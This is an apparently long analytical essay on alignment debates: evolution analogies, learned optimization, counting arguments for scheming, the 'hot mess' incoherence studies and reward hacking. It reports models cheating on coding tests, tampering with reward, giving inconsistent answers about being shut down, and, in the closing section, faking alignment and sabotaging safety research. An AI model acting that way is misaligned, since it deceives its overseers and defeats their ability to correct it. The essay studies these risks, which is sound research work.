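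The single case of evolution shows that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it, but not that this nearly always happens. After one observation, Laplace's rule of succession, a method for estimating a frequency from a few observations, gives only a two-in-three chance that the next case will turn out the same way. Alignment theorists need a further reason to conclude that training will "almost certainly" do so.

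### Learned optimization

The comparison involves two optimizers, natural selection and a human brain that makes plans. For training to repeat the pattern, the network would also have to become something like a planner. Hubinger and colleagues called this possibility learned optimization in 2019. They counted a system as an optimizer if it performs an internal search, a test that Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) was deliberately mechanical.

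Training might favour search because search is compact. A navigation program for a city with 1,000 junctions could store the best route from each junction to every other, 999,000 routes in all, or it could store the map and one procedure for finding short routes. The map and procedure take less space and still work when a road closes. A network trained to handle many situations with a limited number of weights could similarly learn to search instead of storing answers.

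Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse case, now usually called scheming. Suppose a model has long-term goals of its own and understands that training could change them. It might then behave as its trainers want until they can no longer change it. Its test scores would look the same as those of a model that shared its trainers' goals.

Small transformers can learn to perform something close to gradient descent on the examples in their input, so neural networks can evidently contain an optimizer. However, fitting a line to a few examples is very different from making plans to affect the world.

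### What reward does to a network

Alexander Turner made the most influential reply from the practitioners' side, although he came to it from the theory of power-seeking. His 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", on his website TurnTrout, is about agents that would choose reward without the task over the task without reward. He argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce them. In a simple version of the method, each weight changes according to

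θ → θ + ε R ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights, and R is the reward. A positive reward makes the action just taken more likely, and a larger reward makes the change larger. The rule works the same way whether or not the model has any notion of reward.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each piece of trash it puts in a bin. It could receive 10 by pressing its own reward button, but at the start it does this only once in a billion attempts. Over a million attempts, there is about a 0.1% chance that it presses the button at all. Training will therefore almost certainly strengthen the behavior that puts trash in the bin, not button-pressing, despite the button's larger reward.

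Turner adds that a robot which already cares about trash, and understands the button, has a reason not to press it. Pressing it would make the robot care about buttons instead, so less trash would end up in the bin. In a footnote, Turner includes Pope's point that the robot might still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its values. That would be the self-protection Omohundro predicted rather than reward-seeking.

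The essay corrected a mistake. In a March 2024 memo on TurnTrout, Turner quotes Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning is unpromising because it typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Developers later used reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful. Turner also argues that selecting for reward in training need not make an agent want reward, since evolution selected for fitness without producing people who pursue it.

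Yudkowsky and Turner agree that training an AI for a target need not make it want that target, but they draw opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky concludes that developers can't choose what an AI wants by choosing its loss function. Turner thinks the premise rules out one particular route to disaster, and that developers should ask which habits each reward will strengthen instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize.

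Turner's argument is weaker for agents that plan. A robot that knows what the button does, and picks whichever action it predicts will bring the most reward, presses it on the first attempt. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to methods like the one above, which adjust behaviour directly without a model of the world. He suspects the important factor is how much of an agent's computation goes into search while it is acting. The objection is a serious one for the kind of planning machine that LeCun wants to build.

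Another difficulty is that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner had reasoned that an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training, so training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. In a later reassessment on TurnTrout, he concedes the difficulty and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, partly because the text models learn from also includes claims that clever AIs seek reward. He still expects that ordinary training won't produce it, but says he would be proved wrong if a model, without being trained or told to, chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

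As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although researchers had tried to nudge it to do so. The experiment is good evidence about tampering, but a model could also do a task honestly because it expects a reward, and Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test reliably for that motive.

### What evolution could not reward

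In 2023, Quintin Pope objected to the evolution argument itself. He pointed out that natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up a brain that learns from its own experience. He compared the genome to the training code and the connections in the brain to the weights, which gradient descent changes directly. What people learn dies with them unless they teach it to someone, so evolution only indirectly influenced what anyone came to want.

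Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could want it, and natural selection could not favour those who did. Pope compared evolution's position to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape the fuselage before takeoff. A language model, by contrast, learns a good deal about human values from text, and its trainers can reward it for acting on them.

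On this view, ice cream is a poor example of a goal going astray. Evolution supplied a reward for eating sweet, fatty food, so a person who ate ice cream was rewarded and wanted more, which is how reinforcement learning is supposed to work. The lesson for developers would be not to reward bad behaviour. Pope admitted that this is harder than it sounds, because developers often use learned reward models whose errors they don't know.

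He also thinks people misdescribe the move from savannah to city. A modern human has a new brain that has been learning in the city since birth, rather than one that was trained on the savannah and then moved. Two systems that learn from different data usually differ more from each other than one system's behavior differs between familiar and new situations. If so, the comparison with human history makes the step from training to deployment look riskier than it is.

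Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument against the book. They think gradient descent resembles learning in the brain more than it resembles evolution. Their example is a child raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral, who will very likely grow up to agree. Theorists reply that a child's brain is already disposed to pick up the norms of the people around it, and that nobody knows how to build that disposition into a machine. A language model does pick up human norms from text, but it also picks up many other things.

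Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection about levels in *AGI Ruin*. He predicted that readers would say gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than evolution, and replied that they were setting aside the only case in which an outer process had produced general intelligence. His complaint about ignoring evidence is fair, but it doesn't answer Pope's point that evolution differs from training in a way that could explain the result.

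Another reader offered a better answer by replacing evolution with a competent engineer. In this thought experiment, a minor goddess called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have many descendants, so she gives them pain, hunger and a liking for sweetness, tests the design on the savannah, fixes what doesn't work and leaves. She returns to find people exploring video games from their sofas and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Their behavior surprises her even though she understood her purpose perfectly and chose every reward deliberately.

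The story avoids Pope's objection if future AI systems keep learning after release, because developers would then choose a source of rewards, as Ev did, rather than the individual rewards. But the story depends equally on Ev leaving. A developer could stay involved by collecting what the systems encounter, retraining them in batches and checking the result before each update, though this would work only as long as the systems allowed it.

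### Counting possible goals

Some theorists have tried to show that scheming is likely, and not just possible, by counting the goals that could lead to it. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith observed that a model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward honestly, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn it. There are in that sense more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

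*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answered Carlsmith with a parody about a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of ways to answer them all has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the ways that get the 992 examples right get most of the other problems wrong. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should therefore have failed on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

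Neural networks can fit their training data without generalizing. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained classifiers to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. The resulting networks got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on the new examples.

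Evan Hubinger accepted that nobody should count input-output rules like this, but thought one could count the programs or weight settings that produce them. Suppose every program is a string of 100 bits. The rule for addition takes 20 bits, which leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ strings contain it. A program that memorizes the examples needs 90 bits to store them, which leaves 10 free, so there are only 2¹⁰ such programs. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

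Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether it also predicts bad goals. If the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify, and a thousand unintended goals take 35 bits each, the unintended ones are favored by 32,000 to 1. But if the model has already learned from text what people want, pointing to the intended goal might take only 10 bits. If the others still take 35, the intended goal is favored by about 33,500 to 1. Turner made the general point in his memo on TurnTrout that people don't understand the space of weight settings well enough to do this count, and he reports that Hubinger agrees.

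The parody has a more specific weakness. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition gets the next problem wrong. A commenter on the essay argued that a capable schemer would answer correctly during training, because that is its best plan whatever its goal. Training would then have no errors to correct. This argument applies only once a model can scheme, so much depends on which goals it has acquired by then.

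Belrose and Pope also doubt that AIs will have goals in the sense the argument needs. They describe a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With more plans to choose from, they expect the system to pick something strange, such as cleaning the operating room over and over and never operating. They don't expect it to start blackmailing administrators, since the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans and would be unlikely to rate blackmail highly. Their example suggests that such a system could fail its patients without attempting a takeover.

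They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody can't support a figure that low, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They do offer reasons to think that training is biased against schemers, but only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue.

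*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that a "random" goal has no meaning until someone specifies how the goal is chosen, and illustrates this with an old puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

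One reader replied that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the total under almost any sensible way of choosing. The author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would make a creature at least as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, yet evolution regularly produces clever animals with legs because legs are useful. The result depends on how the selection works, which is a reason to compare evolution and gradient descent in detail.

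### Comparing the two processes

| | Evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which set up a brain that then learns | The weights that produce the behaviour |
| How much can change | About 3 billion letters of DNA, under a gigabyte | Often hundreds of billions of weights |
| What an update uses | Which variants left more offspring | A slope for every weight |
| Who sets the target | Nobody | Developers, with details filled in by raters and reward models |
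| Inspection | None | Tests, and a limited view of the internals |
| Repetition | No going back | Developers can restore an earlier version |

Gradient descent and evolution are more alike in a single step than they appear in the table. A simple version of evolution makes a small random change to the weights and keeps it only if the loss falls. Averaged over many tries, the parts of the kept changes that are perpendicular to the gradient cancel out, and what remains points down the slope, as a gradient step does. But with a billion weights, nearly all of a random change is perpendicular to the gradient, so a gradient step of the same length lowers the loss by about 40,000 times as much as a successful random change.

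This efficiency gives trainers much tighter control over behaviour in situations like those in the training data, but it doesn't help them choose between goals that fit those data equally well. In the earlier maze example, a million more mazes with red doors wouldn't show which objective the agent had learned.

Langosco and colleagues found a real case of this, which a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent learn to go for the coin, although it could have learned some other odd rule that fit the new levels.

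The differences at the bottom of the table matter most to the conclusion. Langosco's team could look at what the agent did, guess what had gone wrong, and train again with the coin somewhere else, but nobody did this for our ancestors. This difference is a strong reason to doubt that human history predicts how training will turn out, at least where developers can set up the situation they are worried about.

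Some situations are hard to set up in a test. Soares compares testing an AI to making Bob the mock dictator of a town before giving him the country. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up, so his behavior is weak evidence of what he'll do with an army. Yudkowsky also sees most of the danger in this difference between the test and the real situation. He thinks people could solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but that they won't get those retries because the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone.

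Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between systems too weak to resist and systems too strong to stop. They give the example of Microsoft, which can't easily be shut down but can't take over the world either. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people can notice failures and correct them. That is plausible, and it means the two sides' positions depend most clearly on whether people get repeated chances to correct failures. The argument also requires that failures in the middle range be visible and similar enough to later ones that fixing them helps, and neither would be true of an AI that schemes but waits to act.

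Someone who already knows how neural networks behave may learn little from the comparison with evolution. Its defenders say it gets several basic facts right, since species adapted to one niche do badly elsewhere, much like overfitted models, and mutation rates, like learning rates, have a best value. Critics answer that people noticed these parallels only after the facts about networks were known, whereas studies of the brain suggested useful network designs in advance, such as the layers that many image classifiers use. The brain is probably the better guide to how networks learn, but evolution is the more direct example of one optimizer producing another, which is what worries alignment theorists.

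### Different pressures

In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy argues that animal minds come from one particular kind of optimization. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, compete for status and mates, and deal with allies and enemies, which gave them strong drives for self-preservation, power and dominance. Language models learned mainly by imitating text, then by solving problems for reward, and companies increasingly select among them by how many people use them every day. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution", and thinks anyone who pictures a language model as an animal will predict its behavior badly.

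The difference in pressures also explains some of language models' odd failures. An animal may die if it fails at any one of many tasks, so animals are broadly competent. A language model is not discarded for miscounting the letters in a word, so its abilities are more uneven.

Karpathy's list supports what LeCun and Zador wrote in 2019, that nobody has to build a drive to dominate into a machine. It doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot guards its power supply because its plans depend on it, without needing an instinct to do so. Commercial pressure also produces its own problems. Karpathy writes that a model selected in this way "deeply craves an upvote from the average user", and connects this with sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Turner would object to "craves", since a model can flatter people without wanting anything, but in either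 case the selection favoured flattery that no developer intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares count sycophancy as evidence for their view. According to Barnett and colleagues, an appendix to the book lists it with cheating on coding tasks, blackmail in a test scenario and antisemitic rants as signs that AIs have "alien drives". The reviewers answer that people also flatter, cheat, blackmail and rant, so the list fits human drives better than alien ones. They seem to be right about that, but it is limited comfort because, as one reader of the review remarked, a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be a disaster.

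The reviewers mainly object that nothing a model does could count against the theory. When a model behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a sign of strange drives, and when it behaves well, they say its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. Most people would dismiss that suspicion because they have met many coworkers and know how rarely this happens. The record on AI, by contrast, covers systems that mostly had little to gain by behaving badly, and when the review appeared in November 2025, most people knew them as chatbots.

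Karpathy qualifies his own contrast between language models and animals. Language models are not products of biological evolution, but they learn from writing by humans, who are, and that writing is full of people who want to stay alive. A model could therefore pick up a habit of self-preservation by imitation, without undergoing natural selection for survival. Bengio thinks some of models' self-preservation comes from this imitation.

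## Whether trained models pursue goals consistently, 2023 to 2026

A model that learns drives from human writing might also learn human inconsistency. People abandon plans, undermine themselves and want conflicting things. The chess robot and the coffee robot in the theorists' examples do none of this, and they are dangerous in large part because they never stop pursuing their goals.

In the essay that reported his survey, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that intelligence would bring supercoherence, his term for acting only in pursuit of one goal. He wrote that humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, and "we are total hot messes". He also wrote that when a language model did something unexpected, it was almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Usually it had done something poorly thought out, and a small change to the prompt or the random seed would have produced something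 else. He argued that pursuing only one goal is a very strong constraint, which should be harder for a more complex system to satisfy. He therefore proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, who all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then sorted the 60 entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he asked each person about only one trait so that nobody could adjust one ranking to fit the other.

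Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of the same estimated intelligence.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the overall relationship was strong enough to hold despite this, but that the disagreement should make people suspicious of what the coherence question measured. He had phrased that question in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter later pointed out that the first two favour anything with a simple goal, so a thermostat would rate as more coherent than Google. The third is about whether an entity's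 parts work against each other, and something with many complicated goals could score well on it.

Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a similar doubt, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but people understand fewer of a crow's actions. He called the survey a pilot experiment with suggestive results, which seems right because it used 11 raters from one social circle.

Even if the relationship is real, a less coherent system is not necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it has an effectiveness of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effectiveness of 30. A reply to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argued that it is more useful to ask how much influence a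 system has on its surroundings than how coherent it is.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues replaced the opinions with a measurement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and examined whether they went wrong in the same way each time. They used a standard result from statistics:

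average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers spread around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Error on repeated attempts | Average squared error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 or −2 at random | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
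| +1 or +3 at random | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first errs in a predictable direction. Hägele and colleagues associate predictable errors with the theorists' worry that a capable system will steadily pursue the wrong goal. They compare unpredictable errors to industrial accidents. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

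Critics objected to the term "incoherence". RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, made the fullest critique in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 rarely makes a mistake, yet counts as almost completely incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. Neither result fits the ordinary meaning of coherence, which has more to do with whether someone can stick to a plan. Another commenter added that varied behaviour can be a sign of skill, because the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to randomize.

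One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study had not measured how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within one long attempt are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, parts of which he called sloppy, but defended the paper.

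The formula for coding tasks shows how the name "incoherence" can mislead. Each software test either passes or fails. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. An agent that passes 90% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it fails has an incoherence of 0.9. A high score therefore shows only that the agent doesn't fail every time, not that its failures are nonsensical.

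### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question.

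They sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length or, for the software problems, by the average number of actions it took. In all the models and tasks, errors were more incoherent when the reasoning was longer or the model took more actions. The rate of increase differed between models. On the software problems, o3-mini started with the lowest incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less.

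Models could be just as inconsistent when asked about their own future. On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it had one of the highest variances in the dataset. A model with a stable desire to stay on would probably answer more consistently, unless it was hiding that desire.

Models reason longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although average accuracy was similar in both halves.

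*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison doesn't settle the matter. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several others that need longer arguments. Suppose a quick look at a physics problem suggests answer B, while longer calculations can plausibly lead to A, C or D. Any model's longer attempts will then vary more because of the question itself. The median split controls for a question's overall difficulty but doesn't rule this out.

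Another result from the paper makes it doubtful that length alone is the cause. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which allow more reasoning on every question, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made errors less consistent, one would expect incoherence to rise. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct themselves. The correlation is still useful to someone who only wants to predict failures, because a long attempt is a warning sign whatever the cause.

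Averaging several attempts reduced variance much more. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed about the same. For example, if bias² is 1 and variance is 3, incoherence is 0.75. Averaging nine answers cuts the variance from 3 to 1/3 and the incoherence to 0.25. This works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

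### Larger models

The effect of model size was much less clear. As Qwen3 models got bigger, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. A better model can be more incoherent if its bias falls faster than its variance. For example, if bias² drops from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, but incoherence (variance divided by total error) rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

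RobertM accused the paper of selective emphasis, because in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, it fell on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He counted three settings. Results were mixed for the language models, but incoherence clearly rose with intelligence or size in the other two, the 2023 survey and an experiment with small artificial optimizers.

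That count overstates the support for the hot mess theory, because the survey measured opinions about a different kind of coherence and the optimizers were tiny. The language-model results support Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion, that making a model more intelligent does not reliably make its remaining errors more consistent. They don't show that more capable models are generally less consistent, but they are evidence against the assumption that coherence comes automatically with scale.

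### Language models as dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not optimizers by default. They describe the models as dynamical systems, whose next state follows from the current one by some rule, as with a pendulum or the weather. A language model reads the text so far, produces the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this loop requires the text to get steadily closer to a goal. Developers have to train the model both to act as an optimizer and to aim at what they want, and it isn't obvious which kind of training will work better.

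The paper adds that systems that optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, which means that a system picked at random would almost never be one of them. Zador used the expression in 2019.

RobertM thought little of this argument and simply quoted a rebuttal generated by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero among all dynamical systems, but language models do both. Developers don't pick systems at random, so the set of all dynamical systems is the wrong reference class. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was his point, because almost every interesting property, including optimizing, takes hard work to build into a system.

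His reply makes the argument reasonable but much weaker. If developers can train a model to write grammatical English, the rarity of grammatical systems is no guide to how hard it will be to train one that optimizes. Counting arguments for scheming have the same weakness.

To test the idea, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer took steps of a fixed length downhill on a quadratic loss with four variables, about 50 times steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and wrote the positions and steps as strings of digits. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the next step from the current position. In the test, each model started from 4,096 points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each one.

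Larger models followed the optimizer's path for longer and reached a lower loss. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their remaining error was more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This is evidence that a network can learn where to go before it can get there reliably, but the setup limits what the result shows about wrong goals. Every training path led to the same minimum, so the models had no plausible wrong goal to learn. The agent in the maze with red doors, by contrast, had two goals that fitted its training equally well. RobertM objected that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from pursuing a different goal. Variance also has a different meaning here, because the models always chose their most likely next digit. The path from a given starting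 point therefore never changed, and the variance came from differences between starting points.

### Whether inconsistency is reassuring

A commenter who defended the study argued that its results should matter to theorists. If abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do, as Yudkowsky expects, a capable AI should fail consistently, like the agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Mostly random failures are therefore some evidence against the theorists' expectation, though the commenter thought a well-calibrated summary would call them "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

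RobertM answered that a schemer could look friendly and incoherent while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein argued that the framework does cover schemers, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome its developers don't want, which counts as bias. Both can be right, because the measure would register a schemer's bias only on tasks where it acted on its own goal. If the researchers' tasks gave it no reason to do so, it would make only ordinary mistakes, and the measurement would not reveal its goal.

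Inconsistency makes some dangers less likely. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps, and at each step an agent has a 90% chance of staying with it. If the agent never returns to the plan after a lapse, it has only a 12% chance of finishing. But on a 20-step job where a single lapse could wreck a company's database, the same agent has an 88% chance of lapsing at least once. The number of agents also matters, since about 120 of a thousand such agents with the same harmful plan would complete it.

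*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* treats the accidents as the more pressing danger. It distinguishes between agents that lose track of an instruction, agents that never check for a hazard, and agents whose values are wrong for the situation. Suppose a user tells an agent not to touch the customer records, and hours later it deletes them. If repeating the instruction just before the deletion prevents it, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If giving the agent a way to ask for more information prevents it, the agent had failed to check. If neither change prevents the deletion, the failure is more likely to involve the agent's values. The post's prediction that lost instructions explain most of the incoherence in long attempts could be tested on the existing data.

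### Other measures and longer-running agents

A different measure of coherence gives nearly the opposite impression. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It then checked for circular preferences, like those that keep Omohundro's traveller going round between three cities. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The share fell steeply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models.

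The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a model could have orderly preferences on average and still pursue them erratically. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each comparison, with the options in both orders, which removes much of the variance that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. A model that switched its answer every time would count as indifferent between the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also recorded the preferences that models stated in one-letter answers, which may differ from what the same models do over hundreds of actions.

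*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) examined how consistently six agents behaved across tasks, using 9,191 attempts at software problems. It described each attempt by features such as how often the agent edited files or hit an error, and compared attempts by how those features affected a prediction of success. On this measure, where 1 means identical, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.77 across different tasks and 0.56 on repeated attempts at the same task. An agent based on the largest Llama model scored 0.07 and 0.35. However, all the Llama agents used the same supporting software, which may explain part of the gap, and the gap disappeared when the researchers compared the raw features. The measure also describes working habits, which could be very regular without serving any long-term goal.

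Studies of longer runs have found both erratic and persistent failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to the model running out of room for its records. The hot mess theory would predict that the same model does well in one run and collapses in another.

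Goal drift is harder to classify because an average drift score can't distinguish an agent that consistently pursues its old goal from one that wavers between the old goal and the new one. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated agents over more than 100,000 tokens of text and found that all of them tended to stray from their assigned goal under pressure from competing goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models. In one experiment, an agent had to minimize emissions for a time and then switch to maximizing profit. Most models could state the new goal but failed to stick to it, and results varied notably between runs of the same model. In a related test, GPT and Gemini models followed a new goal much better than Qwen and Claude models.

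Nobody appears to have repeated the bias and variance measurement on the agents of 2026, including those involved in that year's security incidents. *From drift to hot mess failures* proposes such a test for long-running agents but reports no results. The findings of Hägele and colleagues therefore describe models available in the summer of 2025, mostly on exam questions and on software problems limited to one hour and 250 messages. These findings are good evidence that those models' errors were less consistent on longer attempts. Whether the pattern continues in agents that work for days is much less certain, because developers have strong reasons to train it away.

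Sohl-Dickstein argued in his reply that AI companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but put no meaningful pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. That claim has become harder to maintain. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training that directly rewards a model for behaving the same way when prompts differ only in irrelevant details. It also argues that long tasks require models to track their progress toward their goals and decide whether to persist after a setback. Training for those skills should reduce variance, and it would also make a model with a wrong goal better at pursuing it.

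More consistent models would also make the choice of training objective more important. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its developers intended. They worry that if the objective is poor, the second kind of bias will dominate as models improve, because better training can remove the other errors but can't correct the objective. Their experiments did not measure this kind of bias because they used tasks with clear right answers, where they thought the objective was largely sound.

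## Reward hacking in training and by agents, 2016 to 2026

Poor objectives were causing visible trouble well before anyone trained a language model with reinforcement learning. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, ramming other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, included reward hacking among its topics and gave the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. The paper presented Russell's worry about badly specified objectives as a fault that engineers could study in existing systems.

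The boat's behavior is easy to fix, for instance by awarding the points for finishing the race. The agent also had no concept of a race, so it could hardly have known that it was cheating.

### Models that know the rules

Newer models seem to know that users would not want them to cheat. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how they behave, searched models' written reasoning for signs of cheating on its tasks. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew this and cheated anyway, so METR classes the behaviour as misalignment.

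If a model cheats because it misreads its instructions, clearer instructions should help. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer's one-week project, tested this with OpenAI's o3. o3 made ten attempts at a task about optimizing a training run, and a language model judged all ten to be cheats. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but adding what the engineer calls a more situational instruction reduced the number to three out of ten. A drop that large would happen by chance only about once in 650 tries. The remaining rate of cheating is much less certain, since three cheats in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

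Another small study, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, tested five models in four scenarios. o3 cheated by far the most, often when its instructions forbade it, and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt. This is somewhat reassuring for practitioners, because developers can probably train down a fault that varies so much. It is less reassuring that the obvious remedy failed and a less obvious one worked.

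An agent can pass a test without doing the job even when it doesn't cheat. METR ran an agent on a few real software tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking In Production RL*. They studied how rewarding a model for cheating during training affects the rest of its behaviour.

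"Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught a pretrained model some ways to cheat on programming tasks, either with invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had directly encouraged. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to look aligned while hiding other aims. When they gave it a piece of safety research to do, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts.

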